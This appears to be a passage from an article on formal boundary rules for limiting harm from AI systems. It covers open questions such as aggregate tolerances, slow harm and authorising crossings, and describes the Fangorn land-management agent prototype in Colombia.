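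4. The tolerance, and whether it applies to each AI system or to all of them together. A commenter on Lakin's post imagined a billion AI systems that each release a little toxic gas and jointly make the planet uninhabitable. In the emissions example, a thousand independent sources with an r of 0.003 would each score about 0.002 bits, but together they would score 1 bit. The tolerance also depends on the noise in the model. Doubling the noise reduces the 0.17 bits to less than 0.05 without any change in emissions.
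5. How to treat slow or steady harm, either with a fixed description of the system from a stated date or with limits on total amounts.
6. Who may authorise a crossing, for what purpose and for how long. Foresters can't wait for a court case while the beetles spread, but permission to remove infested trees shouldn't become permission to clear the forest.

### A trial on land in Colombia

No published work appears to have applied a boundary rule of this kind to a real ecosystem. The closest is probably a 2023 demonstration called Fangorn, which *Gaia Network* describes as a prototype for a more gradual version of Dalrymple's plan. The company Digital Gaia built it with several partners, including Savimbo, which manages community farming and conservation projects in Colombia.

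Each Fangorn agent is a program responsible for one piece of land that, in the developers' phrase, "wants to be" a healthy ecosystem. It combines satellite data with reports from the people who run the project, estimates the land's present state, predicts its future state and, where its model allows, recommends actions that would improve measures of the land's health. It also shares what it has learned with the agents for other land. The developers used GPT-4 to turn research papers, field reports and experts' knowledge into the underlying model.

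Fangorn's design draws on active inference, but its description includes no measure of infiltration and no rule against crossing the land's boundary. The boundary is a polygon on a map, and people chose the measures of health. Fangorn is also meant to improve the land, so it recommends interventions that a strict boundary rule might forbid. The developers didn't have the money to turn it into a finished product.
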